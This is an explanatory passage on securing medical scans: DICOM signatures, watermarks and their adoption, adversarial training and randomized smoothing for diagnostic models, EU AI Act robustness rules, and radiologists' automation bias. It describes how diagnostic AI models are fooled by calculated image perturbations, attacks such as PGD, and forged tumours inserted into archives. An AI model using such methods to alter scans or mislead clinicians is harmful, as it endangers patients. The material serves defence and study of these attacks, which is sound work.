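The scanner first computes a hash of the file, a fixed-length number that depends on every bit of the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash whether the input is one word or a whole CT slice. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit in a computer's memory. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so a changed file has practically no chance of keeping its old hash by accident, and nobody has publicly found two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

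A hash alone would not stop a forger, who could alter the scan, calculate the new hash and put it in place of the old one. The scanner therefore signs the hash with a private key, a secret number. A matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not make one. In RSA, the signature method that DICOM currently specifies, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is another number, d. The signature s of a hash h is

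s = hᵈ mod n.

In words, raise h to the power d, divide by n and keep the remainder. The keys are matched so that anyone can undo the operation and recover the hash:

sᵉ mod n = h.

With n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the scanner signs a hash of 4 by calculating 4⁷ = 16,384 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. This remainder is the signature. A viewing station calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, the original hash. If someone has changed the scan and its hash is now 9, the signature still gives 4, so the station can detect the change.

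With numbers this small, a forger could split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out d. Real keys are far longer. In *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft from the DICOM committee's security working group, Zhang, Ge and colleagues propose an n of at least 3,072 bits, or about 925 decimal digits. Nobody has publicly split a number that long into two large primes.

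The scanner stores the signature in the DICOM file, along with a list of the signed attributes and a certificate, a small file in which an organisation the hospital trusts confirms who owns the public key. The receiving program then recalculates the hash over the signed attributes and compares it with the hash in the signature, according to LEADTOOLS's *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures*, the documentation for a programming toolkit. If any of those attributes has changed or disappeared, the two hashes will almost certainly differ.

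### What DICOM lets a hospital sign

*Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) traces the idea of signing medical images to 1995 and the first signature rules in DICOM to 2001. A file can carry several signatures, each covering all or part of it. DICOM describes three signatures for particular purposes.

| Signature | Who adds it | What it must cover | Patient's name and ID |
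|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | the scanner or other device that made the image | the pixels, details of the equipment, and the numbers that identify the image, series and study | only if the maker chooses |
| Authorization | the technician or physician who approves the image | the pixels, the same identifying numbers, and any values that person could check | yes, if the screen showed them |
| Structured report | the author of a report | the report's content and its lists of the images behind it | not in the minimum |

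None of these signatures is compulsory. DICOM (2024) allows but does not require a device that supports the Creator signature to add one to every image, and the new draft keeps that wording. The Authorization signature in DICOM (2026), by contrast, ties the pixels to what a named person saw when approving them.

DICOM (2026) also still allows signers to use two old, weak hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. For each, researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. A forger who can prepare both files in advance could have the harmless one signed and then substitute the other. This weakness is much less useful for altering a scan that has already been signed, because nobody has publicly shown a practical way to create a file that matches an existing file's hash.

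### One scan, altered in the archive

Suppose the CT scan of the 62-year-old smoker with healthy lungs consists of 600 slices of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 157 million pixels. The scanner writes 600 files, signs each one and sends them to the archive. If a viewing station checked the files now, it would find 600 valid signatures.

Suppose someone with access to the archive draws an 18-millimetre nodule into a scan before the radiologist opens it. If the slices are 1 millimetre thick, the nodule crosses about 18 of them. When the viewing station recalculates the hashes, the signatures on those slices fail.

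Now suppose that the intruder, instead of drawing a tumour, makes every pixel lighter or darker by four shades out of 4,096, choosing the direction for each so that the diagnostic software reports cancer. No radiologist would notice, but all 600 signatures would fail. A hash does not measure the size or visibility of a change, so altering one pixel by one shade would break the signature on its slice just as surely as drawing a tumour.

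The signature check tests whether x′ = x for everything the scanner signed. If so, then R(x′) = R(x), and f(x′) = f(x) as long as the software gives the same answer to the same input. A valid signature therefore rules out both tampering and model fooling between signing and checking. The check works the same way against both attacks because it doesn't depend on the reader or the model.

A failed signature check shows only that x′ ≠ x, which could mean a forged cancer or a harmless change of format. It does not restore the authentic image, so the hospital needs a backup, or the scanner's own copy if the scanner has not yet deleted it. Otherwise the patient needs another scan.

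### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before the image was signed. If someone has interfered with the reconstruction software or stuck a misleading patch on a skin camera, the device signs the false image and every later check of the signature succeeds. The FDA's current advice to manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), also warns that cryptographic checks verify the integrity of data but not their validity.

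Anyone who obtains the scanner's private key can alter a scan and sign it again. According to DICOM's 2024 edition, service or installation engineers typically set the key when they configure the device, so several people may have had access to it. Once a hospital discovers a theft, the organisation that issued the certificate can revoke it, but then every scan the device ever signed becomes doubtful. A certified timestamp limits the damage. The signer sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. If the theft happened on 1 June, a scan with a timestamp from 3 May is still trustworthy, because the thief cannot obtain a timestamp for a past date. DICOM permits these timestamps but does not require them.

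A signature also does nothing unless software checks it. DICOM (2026) calls for systems to validate signatures "wherever possible", but this applies only to products whose makers claim to follow that part of the standard. Eichelberg and colleagues add that anyone who can alter a file can usually delete its signature too. In a hospital where some scanners sign and others do not, the altered scan would look like any other unsigned one. The hospital could catch such files by keeping a list of the scanners that sign and treating any unsigned file from them as suspect.

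Legitimate processing can also invalidate a signature. An archive may trim the padding from a text field or write a number in another form, and either change alters the hash if the signature covers that field. According to Zhang and colleagues' draft for DICOM, merely dividing the compressed data into different pieces can invalidate the signatures on some compressed images. When a hospital removes the patient's details to make a research copy, the copy usually gets new identifying numbers, which invalidates the scanner's signature even if the pixels are unchanged.

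DICOM's main rule for handling format changes makes the receiver trust the archive instead of the scanner. Before forwarding an image, a system that follows this rule removes any signatures that the changes may have invalidated and adds new ones, which cover the data it could verify when the image arrived. If someone altered the smoker's scan in storage and the archive re-signed it before sending it, the signature check in the radiologist's viewer would still pass. The bit-preserving option in DICOM (2026) is safer because the archive must pass on every value exactly as it received it, so the scanner's own signature stays intact.

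Finally, many images have no signature. A patient may bring a disc from a clinic whose scanner cannot sign, and a claimant or the author of a research paper may submit an ordinary picture file. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, exported real X-rays from their hospital's archive as JPG files, which is normal in research. Exporting to JPG drops any signature stored among the DICOM attributes. As long as most authentic images lack signatures, an insurer or a journal editor cannot infer anything from a missing one. The insurer can ask the hospital for the original file, much as the South Korean insurer compared its claimant's papers with hospital records.

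Plain hashes could still help insurers detect one known type of fraud, the reuse of the same X-rays under several patients' names, as in Ohio and Pune. Identical pixels produce the same hash, so an insurer that hashed the pixels of every submitted image could find exact copies without comparing pictures by eye. Saving a copy with slightly different compression would defeat this check, although a person would still recognise the two pictures as the same.

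### When the signature is valid but the name is wrong

Suppose patient B's scan turns up in patient A's record. Whether a signature reveals this depends on how the scan got there.

If someone replaces patient B's name with patient A's inside the file, the minimum Creator signature remains valid because it covers the pixels but not the name. It also covers the study's identifying number, which the hospital's scheduling system may link to B. If so, checking that number against the booking would expose the swap. The signature fails if the scanner's maker included the name and ID among the signed attributes, or if a technician signed the image while the name was on the screen.

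If patient B's file is stored in patient A's record with B's name still in the file, every signature is valid. Software or a person can detect the error only by comparing the name in the file with the name on the record.

If the technician selects the wrong patient before a scan, the scanner signs an image with the wrong name attached. Checking the signature cannot reveal the mistake, but comparing the scan with earlier images of the named patient might.

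The minimum list omits the patient's name, probably because hospitals may replace an outside patient ID with their own, so a signature covering the ID would fail at the first lawful transfer. Separate signatures for the pixels and the identity would solve this. A transfer would then break only the identity signature, which the receiving hospital could replace after checking who the patient is.

### Other protections that people confuse with signatures

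Hospitals use several measures that also protect scans. The table applies each to the smoker's scan, altered in the archive after it arrived safely.

| Measure | What it protects or records | Effect on the altered scan |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | the file while it travels between two machines | none, because the change came later |
| Access control | who may open or change files | may keep an outsider out, but not someone with permission |
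| Audit log | who did what, and when | may show which account changed the files |
| Digital signature | the signed data since the moment of signing | fails |
| Fragile watermark | the pixels since someone marked them | breaks, and can show where |
| Robust watermark | the owner or source of the image | may stay readable, so gives no warning |
| Content credentials | a signed history of the file | fail, if software checks them |

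Encryption in transit usually means Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. DICOM has supported it since 2000. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered scans inside a hospital in a staged break-in, then asked the supplier of its archive software for comment. The company, which had more than 2,000 installations, confirmed that its hospitals did not switch encryption on because "it is not common practice". Properly configured encryption would have protected the scans on that connection, but it does not protect a file after it arrives.

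Access control and audit logs depend on knowing who the user is. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that until 2004, DICOM gave a viewing station no way to tell the archive who was asking for an image. They also warn that the log server is an attractive target. Many archives lack more basic protection. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, the security company Trend Micro counted 3,627 DICOM servers that anyone could reach from the internet in November and December 2025. Mirsky and colleagues had found 1,849 in a quick search for their 2019 paper. Part of the difference may come from more thorough searching.

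A watermark is information hidden in the pixels. A fragile watermark is meant to break when anyone changes the image. One simple design divides a slice into 1,024 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. For each square, a program uses a secret key and everything except the last bit of each pixel to calculate a 256-bit hash, then writes the hash into the 256 last bits. This changes each pixel by at most one shade out of 4,096. Someone with the key can later recalculate each square's hash and compare it with the stored one. With pixels 0.7 millimetres wide, an 18-millimetre nodule is about 26 pixels across and would touch four to nine squares in its widest slice. If someone had added or removed the nodule, only those squares would fail. The radiologist would then know where to look, whereas an ordinary signature shows only which slice has changed.

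A robust watermark is designed to survive compression and similar changes, so it is useful for identifying a hospital or an owner. The same durability makes it a poor check on the content. If the mark is still readable after someone has added a nodule, a viewer that relied on it would accept the forgery as the hospital's own scan. But a robust watermark is harder to remove than a signature. The simple fragile watermark lacks this advantage because overwriting the last bits erases it.

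Content credentials are a newer format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body concerned mainly with ordinary photographs, video and documents. A credential is a signed history of a file. The camera might record that it took the picture, an editing program that it cropped it, and a generative model that it filled in a corner. Each program adds its entry and signs a hash of the new version. A legitimate edit therefore extends the record, whereas it would invalidate a single signature. But every program that handles the image has to support the format, and a screenshot carries none of the history. Image generators that attach credentials to their output make honest users easier to identify, but a forger can strip the credentials or choose a generator that does not attach any.

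### How many hospitals sign their scans

Mirsky and colleagues considered a signature from the scanner the best way to detect their attack. Some makers of archive software offered signatures in 2019, but the team had never seen an archive that used them and had found no medical product that used watermarks. A year later, Eichelberg and colleagues wrote that very few scanners could sign images or encrypt their traffic. Hospitals applied such measures, if at all, only to scans sent outside their own networks.

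As of December 2026, there appears to be no published count of the hospitals that sign their scans or check signatures. The available evidence suggests little has changed. Zhang and colleagues' draft describes the existing signature rules as many years old and notes that most systems no longer support the certificate format the rules require. If thousands of hospitals used signatures every day, the rules would probably have needed fixing sooner. The draft does mention "decades of old signatures" that future software may have to verify, so some signed images must exist.

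Programmers can add signatures with DCMTK, a free toolkit for building DICOM software. OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference* documents the Creator signature in version 3.7.0. However, MedCrypt's undated article *Why Secure DICOM is Poorly Accepted* describes support among vendors and hospitals as "surprisingly limited". MedCrypt sells security for medical devices, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but its account agrees with the independent ones.

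Researchers still recommend signatures as something new. In March 2026, the study that the RSNA reported on proposed that scanners automatically attach an invisible watermark and a signature linked to the technologist. In July, Wang and colleagues called for labelling and provenance tracking.

### Why hospitals have not adopted them

Eichelberg and colleagues describe a deadlock. Hospitals do not ask for scanners that sign images because little of their other equipment can check signatures, and manufacturers do not build the feature because hospitals do not ask for it. One large purchaser could break the deadlock by requiring signed images in its contracts, though several practical objections would remain.

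Every scanner needs its own private key and certificate. Certificates expire, and in 2020 there was no accepted standard for renewing them automatically across a hospital's imaging equipment. This is probably the most serious objection to signing images, because one lapsed certificate could make a whole day's scans look suspect. But hospitals must do the same work to encrypt their connections, and commercial services already issue and manage certificates. Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, used one of these services in the model hospital network they built for the US standards institute NIST.

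Hospitals keep scanners for many years and cannot simply add new software to them. Eichelberg and colleagues cite a proposal to put a very small computer between the scanner and the network to sign each image and pass it on. This computer would also sign images altered before they reached it, so it belongs as close to the scanner as possible.

A signature typically remains trustworthy for only a few years, because computers get faster and certificates expire, but archives may keep images for much longer. Signing every image again is impractical for a large archive. A hospital could instead list each day's image hashes, hash the list, and obtain a certified timestamp for that one hash. It would still have to renew the timestamps every few years, but there would be 365 for each year of images instead of millions.

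Suppose one file in 10,000 loses its signature for a harmless reason. If these failures are independent, about 6 per cent of 600-slice scans will contain at least one such file. A department that reads 50 of these scans a day would get about three false alarms a day, and its radiologists would soon ignore them. Bit-preserving storage would prevent many of these failures. Viewing software should also show a warning without blocking the image, because a surgeon with a bleeding patient cannot wait for an investigation.

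The time needed to hash a large scan was a stronger objection in 2001 than it is now. At two bytes per pixel, a scan of 157 million pixels is about 314 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in a second or so.

**Watermark noise.** Mirsky and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may avoid watermarks because the added noise could harm a diagnosis. The noise should have little effect on a finished classifier. In the million-pixel image example, random shifts of about four shades per pixel moved the score by only 0.001, and the simple fragile watermark changes a pixel by at most one shade.

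Watermarks are riskier in training images. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that if only some of the images carry watermarks, a network may learn to recognise the mark instead of the disease. For example, if a cancer centre marks its scans and a screening clinic does not, the mark predicts cancer. The argument about random shifts does not apply here, because training adjusts the weights to match the mark. Some designs hide the mark only in the image background, but software cannot reliably find the background in every kind of scan. Checking the mark also requires the secret key, and nobody has standardised the method. Signatures avoid these problems because they leave the pixels unchanged and anyone can check them with a public key.

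### What NIST and the FDA ask for

For NIST's voluntary guide, Cawthra and colleagues built a laboratory version of a hospital imaging network, with simulated scanners and commercial archive software, and tested whether its protections worked. They encrypted the link between scanner and archive, partly to stop anyone altering scans on the way, and captured the traffic to confirm that it was encrypted. They divided the network into zones, let each department see only its own images, kept logs, and installed software that watches for unusual traffic. They also monitored the servers' system software files, which would detect an altered program on the archive server but not an altered scan. These protections therefore make it harder for an intruder to reach the smoker's scan, but do less to help a radiologist recognise that the scan has been altered.

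The FDA's guidance of 3 February 2026 is for manufacturers of any device that contains software, including scanners. US law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan for security flaws, list their software components, and have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The guidance gives non-binding recommendations for meeting these requirements.

Several of the FDA's recommendations apply to scans. A device should verify the integrity of all incoming data, whether stored or in transit, and be able to prove that the data it sends are authentic. A signature that the scanner adds and the viewing station checks would do both, although the FDA's examples for outgoing data are pacemakers and glucose monitors. Manufacturers should not rely on simple error-detecting codes, which catch accidental damage but not deliberate changes. They should design devices so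 that extracting the keys from one does not reveal the keys of others, and decide in advance how a device will respond when a check fails.

In its guidance, the FDA also advises manufacturers not to use cryptographic methods that current standards have deprecated or disallowed. A scanner that signed its images with MD5 would go against this advice but still comply with the 2026 edition of DICOM.

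## Making the diagnostic model robust

A signature check helps only if somebody signed the image, and few hospitals appear to sign theirs. Developers can also adjust the diagnostic model, or how a hospital runs it, so that a small change to the image no longer changes the answer, a property called robustness. Robustness is meant to prevent model fooling. It does little about a forged tumour, and too much of it may make a model worse at finding real tumours.

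### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training fits a model's weights to the most misleading version of each training image that a search can find, instead of to the image itself. The developer tries to solve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In this expression, x is a training image, y is its known diagnosis and θ (theta) is the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from y, and E is the average over all training images. For each image, a program looks for the perturbation δ, no larger than the limit ε, that raises the loss most. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower that loss, and the two steps repeat many times. The diagnosis y stays fixed, so the method assumes that no change within the limit could alter what a reader would report.

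The simple million-pixel classifier described earlier shows why this helps. The absolute values of its weights add up to 1,000, so a shift of 0.001 per pixel can move its score by 1 and raise the probability of cancer from 38 to 62 per cent. Adversarial training favours a smaller total. With a total of 100 and the same starting score, the same shift would move the score by only 0.1 and raise the probability to 40 per cent, still below the hospital's threshold. But to reduce the total, the model has to give up many weak clues, some of them genuine, which is one reason adversarial training usually somewhat reduces accuracy on untouched images.

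No formula gives the worst perturbation for a neural network, so a program has to search for it and can miss it. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in small steps that each raise the loss, and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the limit. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) called adversarial training the most successful defence without a mathematical guarantee, but noted that stronger attacks had later broken many defences that lacked one.

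The result of a robustness test can depend on the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) tests whether rounding a model's weights to 8-bit numbers, done so that it can run on small devices, also protects it from attack. The model recognises malaria in microscope images. After rounding, it classified 97.9 per cent of untouched images correctly and resisted perturbations calculated in a single step, but its accuracy under PGD fell to 0.00 per cent.

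### Adversarial training on medical questions

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The study used about 89,000 multiple-choice questions on eight kinds of image, including CT, MRI, ultrasound and skin photographs, and kept a fifth for testing. The model first learned to imitate correct answers, then went through reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored its written reasoning and training favoured the better-scored answers. Both stages included perturbed inputs. The team tested the model on images attacked with PGD.

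| Model | Accuracy on untouched images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL as downloaded | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Trained on the medical questions, no defence | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Trained on the medical questions with perturbations | 91.47% | 84.45% |

The defended model scored 59 points higher under attack than the undefended one and just under 3 points lower on untouched images. Its gain under attack over the downloaded version was smaller, at 25 points, because medical training without a defence had made the undefended model much easier to fool.

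The attack also seems not to have been very strong. White-box attacks cut the accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' undefended classifiers to zero, and PGD did the same to the malaria model, but Pramana and colleagues' undefended model still got a quarter of its answers right. Their paper gives the limit on the perturbations used in training but not on those used in the test, so readers can't tell how large a change the model withstood. The main text describes perturbing the image, while the appendix says that training perturbed the embeddings, the numbers into which the model converts its input.

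Pramana and colleagues credit part of the result to reasoning, because a version that answers directly scored 82.27 per cent under attack. But the reasoning version had also gone through an extra stage of adversarial training. Without any adversarial training, it did no better under attack than the direct version (25.14 against 26.07 per cent).

The team tested only PGD on images and acknowledges that it did not try other ways of calculating perturbations, attacks through the text, or attacks designed around the defence. The 84.45 per cent figure therefore does not cover instructions written into the image.

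### Filtering the image at the time of use

A hospital that buys its software cannot retrain it, but it may be able to process each image before the model analyses it. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested three such defences on a model that outlines thyroid nodules. They trained the model on ultrasound clips from Stanford and attacked one frame from each of 31 test nodules. One attack added noise resembling speckle, the natural grain of ultrasound, mostly around the nodule's edge. The other disturbed the image's texture by altering some of its frequencies.

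The table gives Dice scores, which measure how well the model's outline overlaps the radiologist's. The score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap.

| Defence | Untouched images | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Average over five randomly resized and blurred copies | 0.758 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
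| Fixed noise filter | 0.757 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Five randomly altered copies, weighted by agreement | 0.761 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Against the speckle attack, each defence recovered between 28 and 36 per cent of the lost score, and the simple filter did best. Against the frequency attack, none of the gains was statistically significant. This result is inconclusive, as Dietrich and McShannon say, because with 31 nodules the study had less than a 5 per cent chance of detecting effects as small as those it measured.

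The defences hardly changed the Dice score on untouched images, but the noise filter made the model's outlines larger. They covered 81 per cent of the nodule's area instead of 76, but also took in more healthy tissue. A measure of the largest gaps between the model's outline and the reference outline rose from 33 to 41 pixels, on images 256 pixels wide. Doctors use a nodule's size to decide what to do about it, so enlarging the outlines is a drawback even if the Dice score stays the same.

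The attack program steered its search with the radiologist's correct outline, an advantage a real attacker would not normally have. However, it targeted the undefended model and never adapted to the filters, whereas an attacker who knew about a filter could look for a perturbation that survives it. It is also uncertain whether these attacks count as model fooling, because no clinician judged the altered images and the speckle attack changed some pixels by about a quarter of the full brightness range.

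### A guarantee from random noise

Researchers developed randomised smoothing to escape the cycle of defences and stronger attacks. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If it classifies 95 per cent of the noisy copies of a healthy scan as "no nodule", it returns "no nodule".

An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes cannot change. Cohen and colleagues worked out how many could change in the worst case. With two possible answers, a share p of votes for the winner and noise of strength σ (sigma), the winner's share after the perturbation is at least

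Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

Here Φ (phi) is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ reads the same curve backwards. The answer is safe as long as this share stays above one half, which means as long as

‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645, so if σ is 0.5 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.82. No perturbation smaller than that can change the answer. The result holds for any classifier, and no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier than its votes.

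The certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same within the radius, but that answer may still be wrong. The certificate is also calculated from a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance, chosen in advance, that it is wrong. The radius of 0.82 is small. Shifting each pixel of a million-pixel image by 0.001, which nobody would notice, gives a perturbation of size 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. This is outside the radius, and the share of votes for "no nodule" could fall to 36 per cent.

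Larger radii need more noise, which hides detail. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on a standard set of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifier tuned for a radius of 0.5 was right about 67 per cent of untouched pictures, and for 49 per cent they could guarantee a correct answer within that radius. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 per cent.

Running a model many times per image also takes a lot of computation. Pramana and colleagues present smoothing as the second half of their defence, but they publish no certified results and describe scaling it to realistic medical workloads as an open problem. Their 84.45 per cent was therefore measured against one attack and is not guaranteed.

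### Resistance to ordinary noise

A model that copes with blur, compression and other accidental changes can still be easy to fool, because coping with them shows only that it works well on average, and an attacker looks for the inputs it handles worst.

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how models cope with accidental image degradation, with no attacker involved. It applied 40 kinds of degradation to eight types of medical image. Twelve were general, such as blur, compression and rotation, and 28 imitated faults of particular machines, such as ghosting in MRI or shadows in ultrasound. On medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, had the highest accuracy on clean images (67 per cent) but lost 36 percentage points on degraded ones, while the medical model MedGemma lost only 3.

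MedGemma was the most stable model in this test, yet in Shiroshima and Takemoto's study more than 80 per cent of the perturbations calculated on it succeeded. The two teams may have used different versions, but we would expect this contrast from the way small changes add up.

Smoothing connects the two kinds of robustness, but the classifier must tolerate noise much larger than the attack it is certified against. In the example above, the random noise on a million-pixel image has a total size of about 0.5 × √1,000,000 = 500. Tolerating it guarantees safety against a calculated change of 0.82, which is about 600 times smaller. Tolerating the mild blur and grain found in hospitals is not nearly enough for such a guarantee.

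Cui and colleagues also found that models that outline organs and lesions were nearly twice as sensitive to degraded images when adapted with LoRA as when all their weights were retrained. LoRA takes little compute because it trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Pramana and colleagues also used LoRA but did not test their model on accidental noise, so their results under attack do not show how it would handle a blurred scan.

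### Should a robust model report a forged tumour?

There is a simple argument that robustness cannot protect against tampering. Robust training trains a model to keep its answer when a reader's finding is unchanged. Inserting a tumour changes the finding, so R(x′) ≠ R(x). A model that reads the image accurately should therefore change its answer and report the tumour, and robust training does not discourage this.

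The claim about inserted tumours is well supported for lung scans, since radiologists who had not been warned of tampering reported the forged cancers in nearly every reading. The description of robust training is weaker, because the training objective limits changes only by their size, ε, and assumes that no change smaller than ε alters a reader's finding.

Real lesions can break that assumption. A 6-millimetre nodule covers about 58 pixels of a typical CT slice. If it is only a tenth of the full scale brighter than the surrounding lung, its size as a perturbation is 0.1 × √58, or about 0.76, which is inside the certified radius of 0.82. A certificate that the answer for a healthy slice will stay "no nodule" would then also prove that the model would miss this nodule if the patient developed it. The same radius is too small to cover the invisible shift of size 1.

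If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the lesion at risk is instead the faint haze discussed earlier, no matter how much of the lung it covers.

Tramèr and colleagues measured this effect on handwritten digits. Their automated method altered 100 digits, keeping the changes within the limit covered by one model's mathematical guarantee, and people read 37 of the results as a different digit. The model kept its original answer on 96 of the 100. Standard robustness tests score answers against the original labels, so they would have counted this as near-perfect performance. On digits that people now read differently, an undefended model agreed with the people 51 per cent of the time, compared with between 8 and 27 per cent for five models built to resist perturbations. The problem grew as the training limit increased, and it appeared even at small limits. Adding rotated and shifted digits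 to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Digits are very different from CT scans, and these experiments allowed very large changes, up to 0.4 of the full brightness range. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other images allowed such strong robustness at the time. They argue that the same conflict must arise in any collection of images with small objects, since a small change is enough to cover one up. Lesions are often small, so the argument applies to them too, but how many real lesions a robust model would miss is an open question. Pramana and colleagues report accuracy by type of image, not by size of lesion, so it is unclear whether the 3 points lost on untouched images include small tumours. A developer could find out by comparing sensitivity to small and faint lesions before and after robust training.

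The objection holds only for lesions whose size is below the limit. An 18-millimetre nodule that differs from the surrounding lung by a fifth of the scale has a size of about 4.6 in its widest slice alone. This is far above the radius in the example, so a robust model should report the nodule whether it is real or forged.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is due to make robustness a legal requirement for medical AI. Article 15 of the Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include most diagnostic software because device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy. They must also cope with errors and faults, and their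 makers must take measures against attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

The article doesn't name a test, a limit ε or a minimum score. It leaves the choice of measures to the maker, based on the risks, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to relate their legal terms to those of machine learning research. The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err. A forged tumour that the model correctly detects in the image does not fit that description, so a product could apparently meet this part of the article and still report a cancer the patient doesn't have.

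These duties were to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. The new date is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026. By that October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems was finished, and it covers quality management. The standards that could specify how to test robustness were still in development.

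The duties may change again before they take effect. The industry association MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) notes that medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and the EU's device rules. However, the July amendment lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

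## Human checking

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and to have human oversight. For diagnostic software the overseer is usually a radiologist, who can do more against some attacks than others.

If an attacker has only fooled the model into reporting cancer in the healthy smoker, a radiologist who reads the scan independently will contradict it, and the disagreement gives the hospital a reason to investigate. If the attacker has instead added a fake nodule to the scan, the radiologist and the model both report it, so nobody has a reason to doubt the finding.

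Adding readers does not change this. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, according to MedTech Dive. If each misses one cancer in five and their mistakes are independent, both miss only one cancer in 25. But if someone has erased the cancer from the file, every reader will miss it unless the erasure left visible flaws.

The radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' study made this shared error when they reported nearly every inserted lung cancer. Readers also made it in a 2026 experiment with fabricated X-rays. Their diagnoses were about 92 per cent accurate on fake and real images alike, according to JUCM, a journal for urgent-care doctors. An accurate diagnosis of a fake image is presumably the one the image was generated to show.

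### Readers who know the software's answer

A radiologist protects the patient from a fooled model only if the model's answer has not swayed the radiologist's own reading. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of the bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale of suspicion, and showed them a grade for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans,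 once with software and once without. Some of the software's alarms were false.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms graded correctly when it was wrong | Brain scans called clear without software | The same scans called clear after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
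| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience protected readers in both experiments, completely in the second, though each figure for the brain scans rests on only 30 readings. The mammogram experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary work, since few hospitals would keep software that was wrong on 12 scans out of 40. But it is a fair imitation of an attack, because a hospital's software may be right for months, and an attacker who then fools it on one chosen scan benefits from readers' trust in it.

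A recent trial in pathology seems more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same lung tissue cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The other 12, or 0.2 per cent of assisted readings, went from right to wrong when the pathologist followed the AI.

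That percentage is small mainly because the AI was nearly always right. For a patient whose image has been attacked, the more relevant figure is how often a doctor who would have been right alone adopts the AI's wrong answer. At most 39 readings in the trial could have tested this: the 12 that changed and the 27 in which the pathologist did not adopt the AI's error. The pathologists therefore adopted the error at least 31 per cent of the time. Doctors might do so less often in an attack, because the software's natural mistakes may fall on difficult slides, where doctors are least sure of themselves, while an attacker could fool the software on an easy one.

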